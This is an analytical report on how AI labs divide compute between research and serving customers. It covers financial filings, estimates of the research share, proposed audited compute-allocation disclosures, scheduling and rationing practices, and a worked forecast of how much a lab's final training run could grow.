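The price is an estimate too. Anthropic signs multi-year contracts and uses cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, so it probably paid less than the usual rent for an H100. Epoch AI allows for prices between about $1.50 and $2.50.

OpenAI provides a check on this method, because it has disclosed its power capacity and reporters have obtained its cloud bills. For the end of 2025, the bills imply 1.64 million H100e and the power capacity implies 1.74 million. For the end of 2024, the estimates are further apart, at 506,000 from the bills and 384,000 from the power capacity. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they refer to a particular date, whereas a bill covers a whole year of rapid growth.

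### What the accounts show

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, about $5 billion (74%) of it on research. In 2025 it spent $16.3 billion, and its projected research spending of about $9 billion would be 55% of that. Epoch AI describes the 2025 split as roughly even. Research spending still grew 1.8-fold between the two years, but other compute spending grew about fourfold.

For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI combines two reports from The Information:

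1. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch AI takes this to mean all research compute.
2. It had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which means that 60% of revenue went on the direct costs of serving customers.
3. Sixty percent of $4.5 billion is $2.7 billion, which Epoch AI takes as the cost of inference.

That gives research 60% of the total. The $4.1 billion was reported, but the $2.7 billion depends on the margin. Research's share would have been 57% with a 30% margin and 65% with a 50% margin. The two amounts add up to the $6.8 billion cloud bill, but this is a weak check because all the figures come from the same outlet.

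Better evidence came from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on October 26, a document American regulators require before a company lists its shares. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of the year. Most of that went to research and development, and by estimate less than a third went to serving customers.

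So serving cost less than $3 billion in those six months. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.6 billion, so serving took at most about a quarter of revenue, compared with 60% in 2025. This helps explain how Anthropic could sell so much more and still use most of its compute for research. It also had a strong motive to prioritize research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it warns investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

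Anthropic's amended filing of November 2026 adds third-quarter figures. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter, more than in the whole first half, and rose from 48% to 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). These totals combine research and serving. If serving still took less than a third of the spending, it cost under $3.3 billion, but its share may have changed.

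The amended filing also shows why a split in dollars can differ from a split in chips. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute cost twice as much per chip, half of the money would have bought only a third of the chips. For a lab that served customers mainly on short-term chips, the dollar split would then overstate the share of chips used for serving.

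Any measured split also goes out of date quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, traces Anthropic's compute spending from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in one quarter of 2026. Much of its future spending is already fixed. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that the company has committed to spend more than $895 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030, and that many customers have no long-term contract. The split will therefore depend on demand, as Amodei said.

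Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They spent even more of their compute budgets on research:

| Company and period | Research compute | Serving | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | About $7 billion | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
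| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | More than half |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai's 95% mostly reflects how few customers it had. It earned only $27 million in those six months, so even a modest research programme would have used much more computing power than serving its customers did.

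### From dollars to FLOP

To find out how large a model a research budget could produce, a forecaster has to convert dollars into FLOP. Denain and Wu use this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Denain and Wu start from the FLOP used to train a published model and calculate what the training cost. Z.ai, for example, spent $216 million on research compute between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and they attribute about $27 million of that to final training runs. They assume Z.ai used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. A forecaster who knows only the budget can rearrange the formula to estimate the FLOP.

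1. An H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.
2. At 25% utilisation, it does 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour.
3. At $2.25 an hour, each dollar buys 4.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
4. So $27 million buys about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spread over all the models Z.ai released.

The 25% utilisation and the $2.25 price are the midpoints of the ranges Denain and Wu consider, which are 15% to 35% and $1.50 to $3.00. Combining the lowest utilisation with the highest price gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the highest utilisation and the lowest price give 2.2 × 10²⁵, almost five times as much. Even a company's audited accounts therefore leave a lot of doubt about how much training it did.

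Reinforcement learning makes the conversion even harder, because generating rollouts uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 5%, a dollar buys a fifth of the FLOP it buys in the example.

### How much research compute goes into final runs

Denain and Wu compared each company's research spending with the estimated cost of the models it released. They matched each period of spending to models released one quarter later, because developers pay for training some months before release.

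| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other research spending per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

OpenAI's 9.6% of research spending is the same money as the 7% of its total compute spending.

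Final runs probably took a larger share of the FLOP than of the money. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix errors. During a final run, engineers work hard to keep every chip busy. If OpenAI's other research had half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would have accounted for 17.5% of its research FLOP.

A company behind the frontier could in theory spend much less on experiments, because the leaders have already tried many of the ideas that don't work. Followers learn what works from publications, rumours and the behaviour of the leaders' models. They can also train on the leaders' output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for this purpose. Even knowing that something is possible saves a follower from exploring alternatives.

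If followers spend a smaller share of their research budgets on experiments, a forecaster who applies OpenAI's split to them will underestimate their models. A follower that puts 22.6% of its research budget into its final training run, instead of 9.6%, could match a leader's final run with less than half of the leader's research budget.

But the evidence that they do is weak. MiniMax fits the theory, but Z.ai does not. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3%, because its reported research spending includes fees to outside compute providers but not the hardware it owns. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu estimate that one of them cost $18 million to train, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That figure is too low, because the calculation removes the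 cost of training the video models but not the cost of the experiments behind them. Still, the real difference between followers and leaders could be small.

### Does inference take two-thirds of AI compute?

Accounts showing that labs use half or more of their compute for research don't conflict with the claim, made in many articles about AI chips, that inference takes two-thirds of all AI compute. A prominent source for that number is the consultancy Deloitte, which predicted in November 2025 that inference would take about two-thirds of AI compute in 2026, up from half in 2025. The forecast covered all inference worldwide, not just inference at the labs.

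The five largest frontier labs used about 38% of the world's AI chips running at the end of 2025. If they used half of theirs for inference, everyone else would need to use 77% of theirs for inference to bring the worldwide inference share to two-thirds. That is plausible, because many of the other chips are used to recommend videos, choose advertisements or run models that somebody else trained.

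Inference's share also depends on whether you measure money or FLOP. Suppose a company spends $2 on inference for every $1 on training, but its chips achieve half the utilisation in inference that they do in training. Inference then takes two-thirds of the money but half of the FLOP.

Even within one lab, rollouts can make the share of compute spent on inference larger than the share spent serving customers. If a lab uses 50% of its chip-hours for serving and 50% for research, and a third of the research chip-hours go to generating rollouts, then rollouts take about 17% of the total and inference takes about 67%. Staff who use the lab's own models to write code would raise the inference share further.

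A forecaster who subtracted two-thirds of OpenAI's 2025 compute for serving would conclude that a third was left for research, but the remainder was about half, judging by the company's accounts. The right number to subtract is the lab's own share for serving, measured in the same unit as its total.

### Chips that cloud partners run

A measured split also depends on whether it includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use when they sell access to a lab's models, since the lab may not be able to switch those chips to research.

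Epoch AI reached its estimate of about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025 as follows:

1. Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of the revenue from these sales.
2. The partners reportedly get about half of the gross margin. If the margin is between 40% and 80%, they get 20% to 40% of the revenue.
3. The sales were therefore worth between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue.
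4. If these customers used a similar share of Anthropic's inference compute, and inference was about 40% of the total, partners ran roughly 10% of all its compute.

In 2025, Anthropic used about 60% of its chips for research, 30% to serve customers directly and 10% to serve customers through partners. If it couldn't reallocate the chips serving customers through partners, it could have used at most 90% for research, even if it had turned away all its direct customers. Research already used two-thirds of the compute Anthropic controlled.

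OpenAI accounts for such chips differently. Before 2026, Microsoft paid for the chips that ran OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, and OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total and thinks they could have been up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. At that size, including them would add 25 serving chips for every 100 in OpenAI's fleet and lower a research share of 50% to 40%.

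So the published shares for the two labs don't measure quite the same thing. Without partner-run chips, Anthropic's research share in 2025 was about 67%, compared with 50% to 55% for OpenAI. Excluding those chips is better for estimating how much training a lab could do. The case for excluding them from OpenAI's total is also stronger now, because OpenAI stopped receiving any revenue from Microsoft's sales after the two companies renegotiated in April 2026.

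### A log that an outsider could check

Labs could replace much of this guesswork by publishing the split. Anthropic took a step toward this in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes how it tracks its use of compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company argued compute is one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify.

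EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of July 13–20, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and AI-driven research took about 12%. These shares don't show how much compute went to customers. But if research took 60% to 70% of the total, AI-driven research took 7% to 8% of all Anthropic's compute. Dean forecast in 2025 that a leading company would reach 6% for research automation only in 2027, though that forecast may have used a narrower definition.

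In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a much fuller kind of report, the verified compute allocation disclosure (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). They want AI companies to slow the development of more capable models by using less compute for it, and a company's rivals would need proof that it had done so. A forecaster could use the same data to estimate training runs.

Under the proposal, a company logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip and when the job ran. For a research job, the entry also records its owner, the code and datasets it uses, and any other jobs it starts. For an inference job, it also records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.

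The company then sorts the jobs into categories, partly by hand and partly with AI. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company:

| Category | What it covers | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Experiments, data generation, training, and internal inference that helps to make models more capable | 64% |
| Customer inference used for training | Answers to customers that later become training data or the basis for it | 2% |
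| Other research | Work with little effect on how capable models are, such as some safety research | 4% |
| Serving customers | All other inference for customers | 19% |
| Safeguards | Models that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | Chips that are switched off or not in use | 7% |

Hours on different chips have to be logged in a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, before anyone adds them up. If a lab does 100 hours of research on GB200s and 250 hours of serving on H100s, a plain count of hours gives research 29%. But a GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so research used about half the compute. The best ratio depends on the job, so Dean and Larsen ask companies to publish the ratios they use.

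Idle chips get their own category, which includes spares, chips under repair and new racks not yet in use. A company's accounts usually don't separate them from working chips, because the company pays for both. In the example, the two research categories take 68% of all compute but 73% of the compute in use. A new site could raise the idle share for a few weeks and make both research and serving seem to shrink.

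Every two weeks the company would publish its estimated split, the method behind it, the conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 projects picked at random from the "other research" category, with larger projects more likely to be picked. Readers could then judge whether those projects belong in that category. Dean and Larsen suggest first putting the reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to publish, and later moving them to financial disclosures, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

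An outside auditor would check each report. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor has to confirm that the chips in the log did what the company reported, and that the company has no other chips in use. The second check requires a complete inventory, which is hard for a lab that rents from several clouds and whose partners also run its models.

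Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company had strong reasons to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of all compute, the error for a lab with 1 million H100e would be 60,000 H100e. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, those chips could do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a large training run.

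It would still be a great improvement. Epoch AI's 90% range for Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025, before any split between uses, runs from 0.84 million to 1.72 million H100e. But nobody has tested the 6% figure on a real lab, and Larsen and Dean (2026) write on their group's blog, in a post introducing *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that they have little confidence in any particular detail.

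### Jobs that don't fit one category

Even an honest company with a perfect log would find some jobs hard to classify. Producing an answer for a customer is serving at the time, but it becomes part of research if the lab trains on the answer months later. Staff use of the lab's own models is also hard to divide. Some customers' contracts forbid the lab to keep their conversations, so the log would include how many tokens they used but not what they used them for.

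Safety research is the most disputed case. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count work with both effects as capabilities research, though they admit they have no precise definition. This would make it harder for a company to understate its capabilities research, but it would also count some valuable safety research against any limit.

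*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses a similar problem for laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute or cost. It proposes seven principles for deciding which activities count, partly to avoid discouraging developers from managing risks. If safety tests counted towards a legal threshold, a developer just below it could stay there by running fewer of them. A regulator might therefore exclude those tests, but a forecaster estimating how much compute a lab could move to training would have to include them.

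## How labs move compute from one use to another

A lab's accounts show how it divided its compute last year, but its managers can divide it differently in the future. Within hours, a lab can lend idle serving chips to its researchers overnight or interrupt a low-priority job. Within days, it can limit customers' usage or give them answers that take less compute. Closing a product, changing a contract or postponing a training run takes months. The fastest methods are not always the most useful, because a large training run needs its chips continuously for months.

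### Within hours: lending chips at night

DeepSeek's customers sent many more requests by day than at night, so the company ran its V3 and R1 models on fewer servers at night and used the rest for research and training. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) gives the company's figures for how many servers its customers used over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. Each server held eight Nvidia H800 chips.

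| | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 278 | 2,224 |
| Average | 226.75 | 1,814 |
| Difference | 51.25 | 410 |

DeepSeek put its costs for the day at $87,072, which is exactly what the average of 226.75 servers would cost at its assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

If DeepSeek had kept 278 servers ready for customers all day, an average of 51.25 of them, or 18%, would have gone unused. That is about 9,800 chip-hours a day. At 25% utilisation, those chip-hours would provide about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over a year, a third of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

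The chips were free mostly at night, so the share available then must have been higher than 18%. For example, if customers had needed all 278 servers for twelve hours a day and a constant smaller number for the other twelve, that number would have been 175.5, leaving researchers 37% of the chips at night and none during the day.

For a lab with 1 million H100e that uses half of them for serving, the same daily pattern would free an average of 92,000 H100e, raising its research compute from 500,000 to 592,000. But a forecaster shouldn't add this to a research share taken from a lab's accounts, because a lab that already lends chips at night may count those hours as research.

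The figures are also old, and the pattern may have changed. Ojha argues in *The Compute Crunch* that chatbots used compute in bursts whereas agents use it persistently, which would leave fewer chips idle at night. Demand also falls less at night for a lab with customers on several continents. But Anthropic still had a clear weekday peak in March 2026, from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, when Americans are starting work and Europeans have not yet finished.

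### Interrupting a job without spoiling it

DeepSeek has since described a more general system. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, covers the whole cluster and can interrupt any running task at any time to make room for a more urgent one. Engineers call this preemption. DeepSeek gives no new figures for how many chips change jobs, but it explains how reinforcement learning rollouts survive an interruption:

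1. The software records every token as soon as the model writes it.
2. When the scheduler takes the chips away, the software pauses and saves the KV cache of each unfinished rollout.
3. When the rollout gets chips again, the model continues from the next token.
4. If a hardware fault has destroyed the cache, the chips rebuild it by reading the recorded tokens as if they were a prompt, which is much faster than writing them again.

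Starting interrupted rollouts from scratch would waste compute and bias training toward short answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 1,000 tokens or 10,000, and the risk of an interruption is 5% for every 1,000 tokens. About 95% of the short rollouts will finish, but only 60% of the long ones. If the software replaces every interrupted rollout with a new one, short rollouts will make up 61% of those that finish, instead of half. The model would learn from too many short answers and start to write shorter ones.

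Agents need a second safeguard, because they practise on simulated computers where they edit files and run programs. DeepSeek records every command and its result. After an interruption, the software reuses the recorded results instead of running the commands again, since some commands do damage if run twice.

With these safeguards, rollouts are a good use for chips that a lab may need back at short notice. Each rollout also needs only one or a few racks, so the lab can take the chips back a rack at a time.

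Large training jobs are harder to stop and start because they need thousands of chips at once. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster whose jobs range from a single server to about 10,000 chips. With the developer's earlier software, finding places for jobs could take tens of minutes, so the developer moved its map of the cluster to a faster database. When part of a job stops, the scheduler tries to restart that part on the same machine, where its data is still loaded, so that the rest of the job doesn't have to move.

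A half-hour delay would waste a tolerable 6% of an eight-hour night but half of a one-hour lull, so short gaps in demand suit only small jobs.

### Within days: giving customers less

When demand exceeds what a lab can serve, the lab can limit usage within days. In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator so popular that Sam Altman said "our GPUs are melting". Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI imposed temporary limits and planned to allow free users three images a day.

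According to Okemwa's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*, Altman later said that OpenAI had also borrowed compute from research and slowed down some features. This is direct evidence from the head of a lab that a lab can move chips from research to serving at short notice.

In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Altman published the order in which OpenAI would meet rising demand. The Stack lists the priorities:

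1. Give paying ChatGPT users more total usage than they had before GPT-5.
2. Serve developers who reach the models through its programming interface (API), up to the capacity already allocated and promised to them.
3. Improve the free version of ChatGPT.
4. Take on new API demand.

OpenAI had room for about 30% more API use and expected to double its fleet within five months. The list ranks customers and leaves out research, so it does not show whether OpenAI was keeping its research chips for research or lending them out again.

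Anthropic used a wider range of methods in early 2026. Each of them saves compute in a different way:

| What Anthropic did | How it can save compute |
|---|---|
| Doubled five-hour usage limits outside peak hours, 13–28 March | Moves requests to quieter hours |
| Made sessions use up their limits faster in peak hours, from late March | Moves or removes requests at the busiest time |
| Lowered the default amount of reasoning | Makes answers shorter |
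| Temporarily removed older models from its coding product | Puts more customers on each remaining model |
| Stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions | Makes the heaviest users pay more or use less |

Anthropic's first measure was a usage promotion, described in its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Tighter limits followed within days, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026). Thariq Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, advised customers to run large background jobs outside peak hours and said that about 7% of users would reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. For subscribers to the most generous plan, the figure was about 2%, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Scientific American reports that some heavy users said they had used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes.

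Moving requests to quieter hours makes the freed chips more useful for training, although the total amount of serving stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek had lowered its peak by 10%, from 278 servers to 250, by persuading customers to wait until night. The average would still be 226.75, so researchers would get no more chip-hours in total. But they could keep 28 servers all day, and a long training run can use those much more easily than servers that have to return to inference every morning.

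Removing older models can free more compute than their popularity suggests, because a half-empty batch takes nearly as long as a full one. In the Kimi example, a GB200 rack takes 919 milliseconds per batch with 100 customers and 969 with 200. If two similar models have 100 customers each, moving everyone to one of them frees a rack and slows answers by only about 5%.

The reasons for these measures are partly guesswork. Alderson, a technology blogger, concludes that Anthropic was deliberately making its products worse to free up compute, and relays staff comments that growth had been "genuinely hard to forecast". Amodei's admission in May that Anthropic had "difficulties with compute" supports this. Alderson also suspects that chips left idle outside peak hours went to reinforcement learning, though Anthropic would rather have sold that capacity to customers. DeepSeek's system shows that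 switching chips this way is feasible, but whether Anthropic did so is still a guess.

Labs could raise prices instead of limiting usage. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that they prefer limits because limits let more people use the product. Ojha says labs are competing for users and can't risk driving them away with higher prices. Limits can also drive users away, and OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, used Anthropic's limits as a selling point. In a memo that leaked in April, she called Anthropic's failure to buy enough compute a "strategic misstep" and linked it to the limits and poor reliability.

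### Within months: closing Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video generator. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company mentioned its focus and growing demand for compute, and said the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. In a later statement, OpenAI spoke more directly of its "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026).

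OpenAI confirmed that compute was one reason for closing Sora, and journalists reported most of the others. *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of compute and that downloads had fallen 45% by January. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026) adds that Sora didn't seem to earn enough to justify its compute and that industry sources thought its models had fallen behind competitors'. Meanwhile, the number of developers using Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had risen to four million a week. Codex could probably make better use of the chips, but OpenAI did not say in its statements that Sora's chips would go to Codex.

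*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, gives the most detailed account of where Sora's chips went. Before the announcement, OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's computing resources to running a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products. If so, the chips moved from one kind of customer to another, and research did not directly benefit.

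Sora's chips were also a small part of OpenAI's fleet. Reports put either Sora's losses or its operating costs at about $1 million a day. At $13 million a year per megawatt, that would pay for 28 megawatts, or about 25,000 H100e, roughly 1.5% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The true share is higher if $1 million was Sora's loss after revenue, and lower if some of the money paid for things other than compute.

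Even 25,000 H100 equivalents could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation, three times as much as GPT-4's training needed. Closing one unpopular product can therefore free enough compute for a useful experiment or a mid-sized model, but not for a frontier training run.

The closure also freed compute that OpenAI had planned to use. The Sora team had proposed training a new video model to work inside ChatGPT, but the company cancelled video generation altogether because of the cost. A lab can move planned compute without interrupting a running job or taking away a service that customers already depend on.

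Winding down the product took longer. The app was due to close on 26 April, about a month after the announcement, but developers could keep using the API until 24 September. OpenAI also gave up a deal in which Disney would have licensed its characters and invested $1 billion. Axios reports that no money had changed hands.

### What holds compute in place

Some labs set a minimum amount of compute for research. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in a May 2026 interview that the company has a level of compute for developing models that it "will not go below", even if that makes it harder to serve customers (transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). Above that level, he said, each team explains what it would do with more compute, and they discuss which use would bring the best return.

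Suppose a lab has 1 million H100e, divides them evenly between research and serving, and sets a minimum of 400,000 for research. If customers suddenly want 30% more, meeting that demand would take 650,000. The lab can move only 100,000 from research, so it must turn away about 8% of the demand. If demand grows further, the lab must tighten customers' limits, because research is already at its minimum.

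Staff use of a lab's own models also competes with customers for compute. Rao said that Anthropic could earn billions of dollars from the compute its employees use, but gives up this revenue because the models help build their successors. Since Claude Code already wrote over 90% of the company's code, taking the models away from staff would slow research even if experiments kept all their chips.

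Contracts protect some serving in a similar way. In Altman's 2025 list, the capacity OpenAI had promised to API customers came before improvements for free users. Anthropic applied its tighter peak limits to the free, Pro and Max plans that individuals use. Companies that build products on a model need reliable access more than free users do, so a lab will usually ration its subscribers before it breaks a promise to a business.

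Compute is harder to move between uses if the chips suit only one job. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia for both research and serving, but Rao said this took years of work to make possible. A year or two earlier, the company would have found it harder to use a sudden delivery of mixed chips.

Lost revenue is the strongest deterrent to moving chips from serving to training. If chips were earning $50 million per megawatt a year from serving, a lab that moved 100 megawatts of them to a four-month training run would give up about $1.7 billion. Renting another 100 megawatts for four months would cost about $430 million at the usual $13 million per megawatt a year. Even if token prices halved, taking chips from customers would cost almost twice as much as renting. A lab therefore has good reason to look for more chips first, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1, and to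 ration customers for the sake of research only when it can't find any.

### When serving crowds out research

A lab with little compute finds it harder to reserve some for research. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that meeting delivery requirements "already consumes the vast majority of our compute". Lin estimated that the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, and said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. ChinaTalk published a translation in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

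Lin knew Alibaba's situation first-hand but was judging American labs from outside. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts support the comparison, since both companies spent more than half of their compute budgets on research in 2025.

Growth in demand does much more damage to a lab that already uses most of its compute for serving. If two labs get 10% more requests and no new chips, and neither rations its customers, their research compute changes as follows:

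| | Serving before | Research before | Research after | Cut in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with an even split | 50% | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| Lab that mostly serves | 80% | 20% | 12% | 40% |

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was in a different position from Alibaba. Its accounts show that only 5% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2025 went on serving. Yet Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that people at Tencent and Zhipu shared Lin's view. Zhipu may have gained many customers by January, or its staff may have agreed mainly that compute was scarce.

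Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, so it has to supply customers with compute whether or not they use Qwen. According to Alderson, its cloud chief said in November 2025 that the company couldn't install servers as fast as demand was growing. Serving will therefore probably crowd out research most at companies with many customers and few chips, wherever they are.

### Do research and serving compete from day to day?

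Heim thinks training and inference constantly compete for compute, while a ChinaTalk reader thinks fixed research budgets largely prevent this. Under a fixed budget, a team gets no more compute when someone joins, so a new researcher speeds up progress only if their ideas are better than the team's average.

The reader named no lab, and there is a clear exception: in 2025, Altman borrowed compute from research. But he called the steps OpenAI took then "unnatural things", which suggests that labs don't normally do this. In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the "amount of pain" in deciding how to allocate compute was rising. He was explaining why OpenAI had put text models ahead of other work, a choice about its plans for the coming months.

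Rao's account of Anthropic partly supports each side. The company guarantees research a minimum amount of compute, much like a budget, but can change how it divides the rest "on a relatively short time horizon". This probably means days or weeks, since teams argue for their shares in meetings. DeepSeek's scheduler works much faster because it follows rules that people set in advance.

Fixed budgets can make the chips that customers don't need at night more useful for research. If research teams always have more experiments waiting than their budgets cover, the lab can start some of them as soon as those chips are free. These experiments are probably less valuable than the ones already running, since teams tend to run their best ideas first, but they cost the lab little more than the electricity.

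Labs most likely move chips easily from serving to research when customers leave them idle, and from research to serving mainly in emergencies or when managers revise the budgets. When labs need extra chips for serving for a short time, they will usually take them from experiments or rollouts, because interrupting a final training run would stop thousands of chips at once. The budget therefore matters much more than daily moves for a run that lasts four months.

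The load graphs Heim wanted to see would show how large that exchange is. The log Dean and Larsen propose would contain the data, because it would record when each job ran. With hourly totals for research and serving, an outsider could see whether research use rises every night while customers sleep, and whether it falls when a new product becomes popular.

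## Putting the steps together: how much could a lab's largest training run grow?

A lab can make its next final training run several times as large if it is willing to change how it allocates its computing power for a few months. The gain depends on where its chips are, what they are used for now and who controls them. No lab publishes all of that, so this example uses an invented lab with 1 million H100e, somewhat fewer than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The invented lab divides them evenly between research and serving, roughly as OpenAI did that year.

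| Site | Final run | Other research | Serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus A | 100,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| Campus B | 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Cloud partner | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| All sites | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

The partner's chips only serve customers. The lab doesn't control them, so it can't train on them.

### From 100,000 chips to 740,000

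An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 35% utilisation, over a run of 90 days (7.776 million seconds), each H100e provides:

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 = 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

The lab can enlarge its run in three stages:

| Chips in the run | Effective H100e | FLOP | Growth | Months of ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present run | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 1× | 0 |
| All research chips at A | 350,000 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.5× | 11 |
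| All chips at A | 500,000 | 1.35 × 10²⁷ | 5× | 14 |
| All chips at A and B | 740,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 7.4× | 17 |

Campus B's 300,000 chips count as 240,000 because the example assumes that they work at 80% efficiency when they train together with campus A.

The last column shows how long the lab would need to reach the same size just by adding chips, if its fleet grew fourfold a year and a tenth of it always went to the final run. For the full shift, that is log 7.4 ÷ log 4 = 1.44 years, or 17 months. OpenAI's fleet grew fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI notes that this roughly matches the growth of frontier training runs, at four to five times a year, but warns that there is too little evidence for a stable trend. If the lab's fleet grew only 2.6-fold a year, like the world's total, matching the full shift would take 25 months.

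The lab can make this jump only once. If it returned to its old split, a run one year later would use a tenth of 4 million H100e and total 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, little more than half as much as the enlarged run. A forecaster who extended the trend from the enlarged run would badly overestimate the next one.

### What the lab gives up

In the first stage, the lab stops every experiment at campus A. Customers lose nothing and campus B's researchers keep working, but the computing power for research outside the final run falls from 400,000 H100e to 150,000. The harm comes later, when the next model lacks the improvements those experiments would have produced.

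The lab can free the other 150,000 chips at campus A in two ways. It can turn away the customers those chips serve, which cuts its serving by 30%. Or it can move those customers to campus B and stop the experiments there. Then it keeps all its customers, but for 90 days it does no research except the final run. The second way is an example of the substitution argument, because campus B does none of the training but takes over serving that would otherwise use chips at campus A.

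In the last stage, the lab loses its direct customers as well, and only the cloud partner still sells access to its models. At OpenAI's ratio of about 900 H100e per megawatt and revenue of $50 million per megawatt a year, the 300,000 chips that served those customers would have earned about $4 billion in 90 days, or $2 billion at half that revenue. The resulting run is only 1.5 times as large as the one the lab could do without losing any customers. Renting the equivalent of campus B for 90 days would cost about $1.1 billion at the usual $13 million per megawatt a year, if anyone had that many well-connected chips to rent out.

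No lab is likely to go that far. A lab that badly wanted a bigger model might stop half of the other research at campus A, which would raise the run to 225,000 chips. That is 2.25 times the present run, an increase equal to seven months of ordinary growth.

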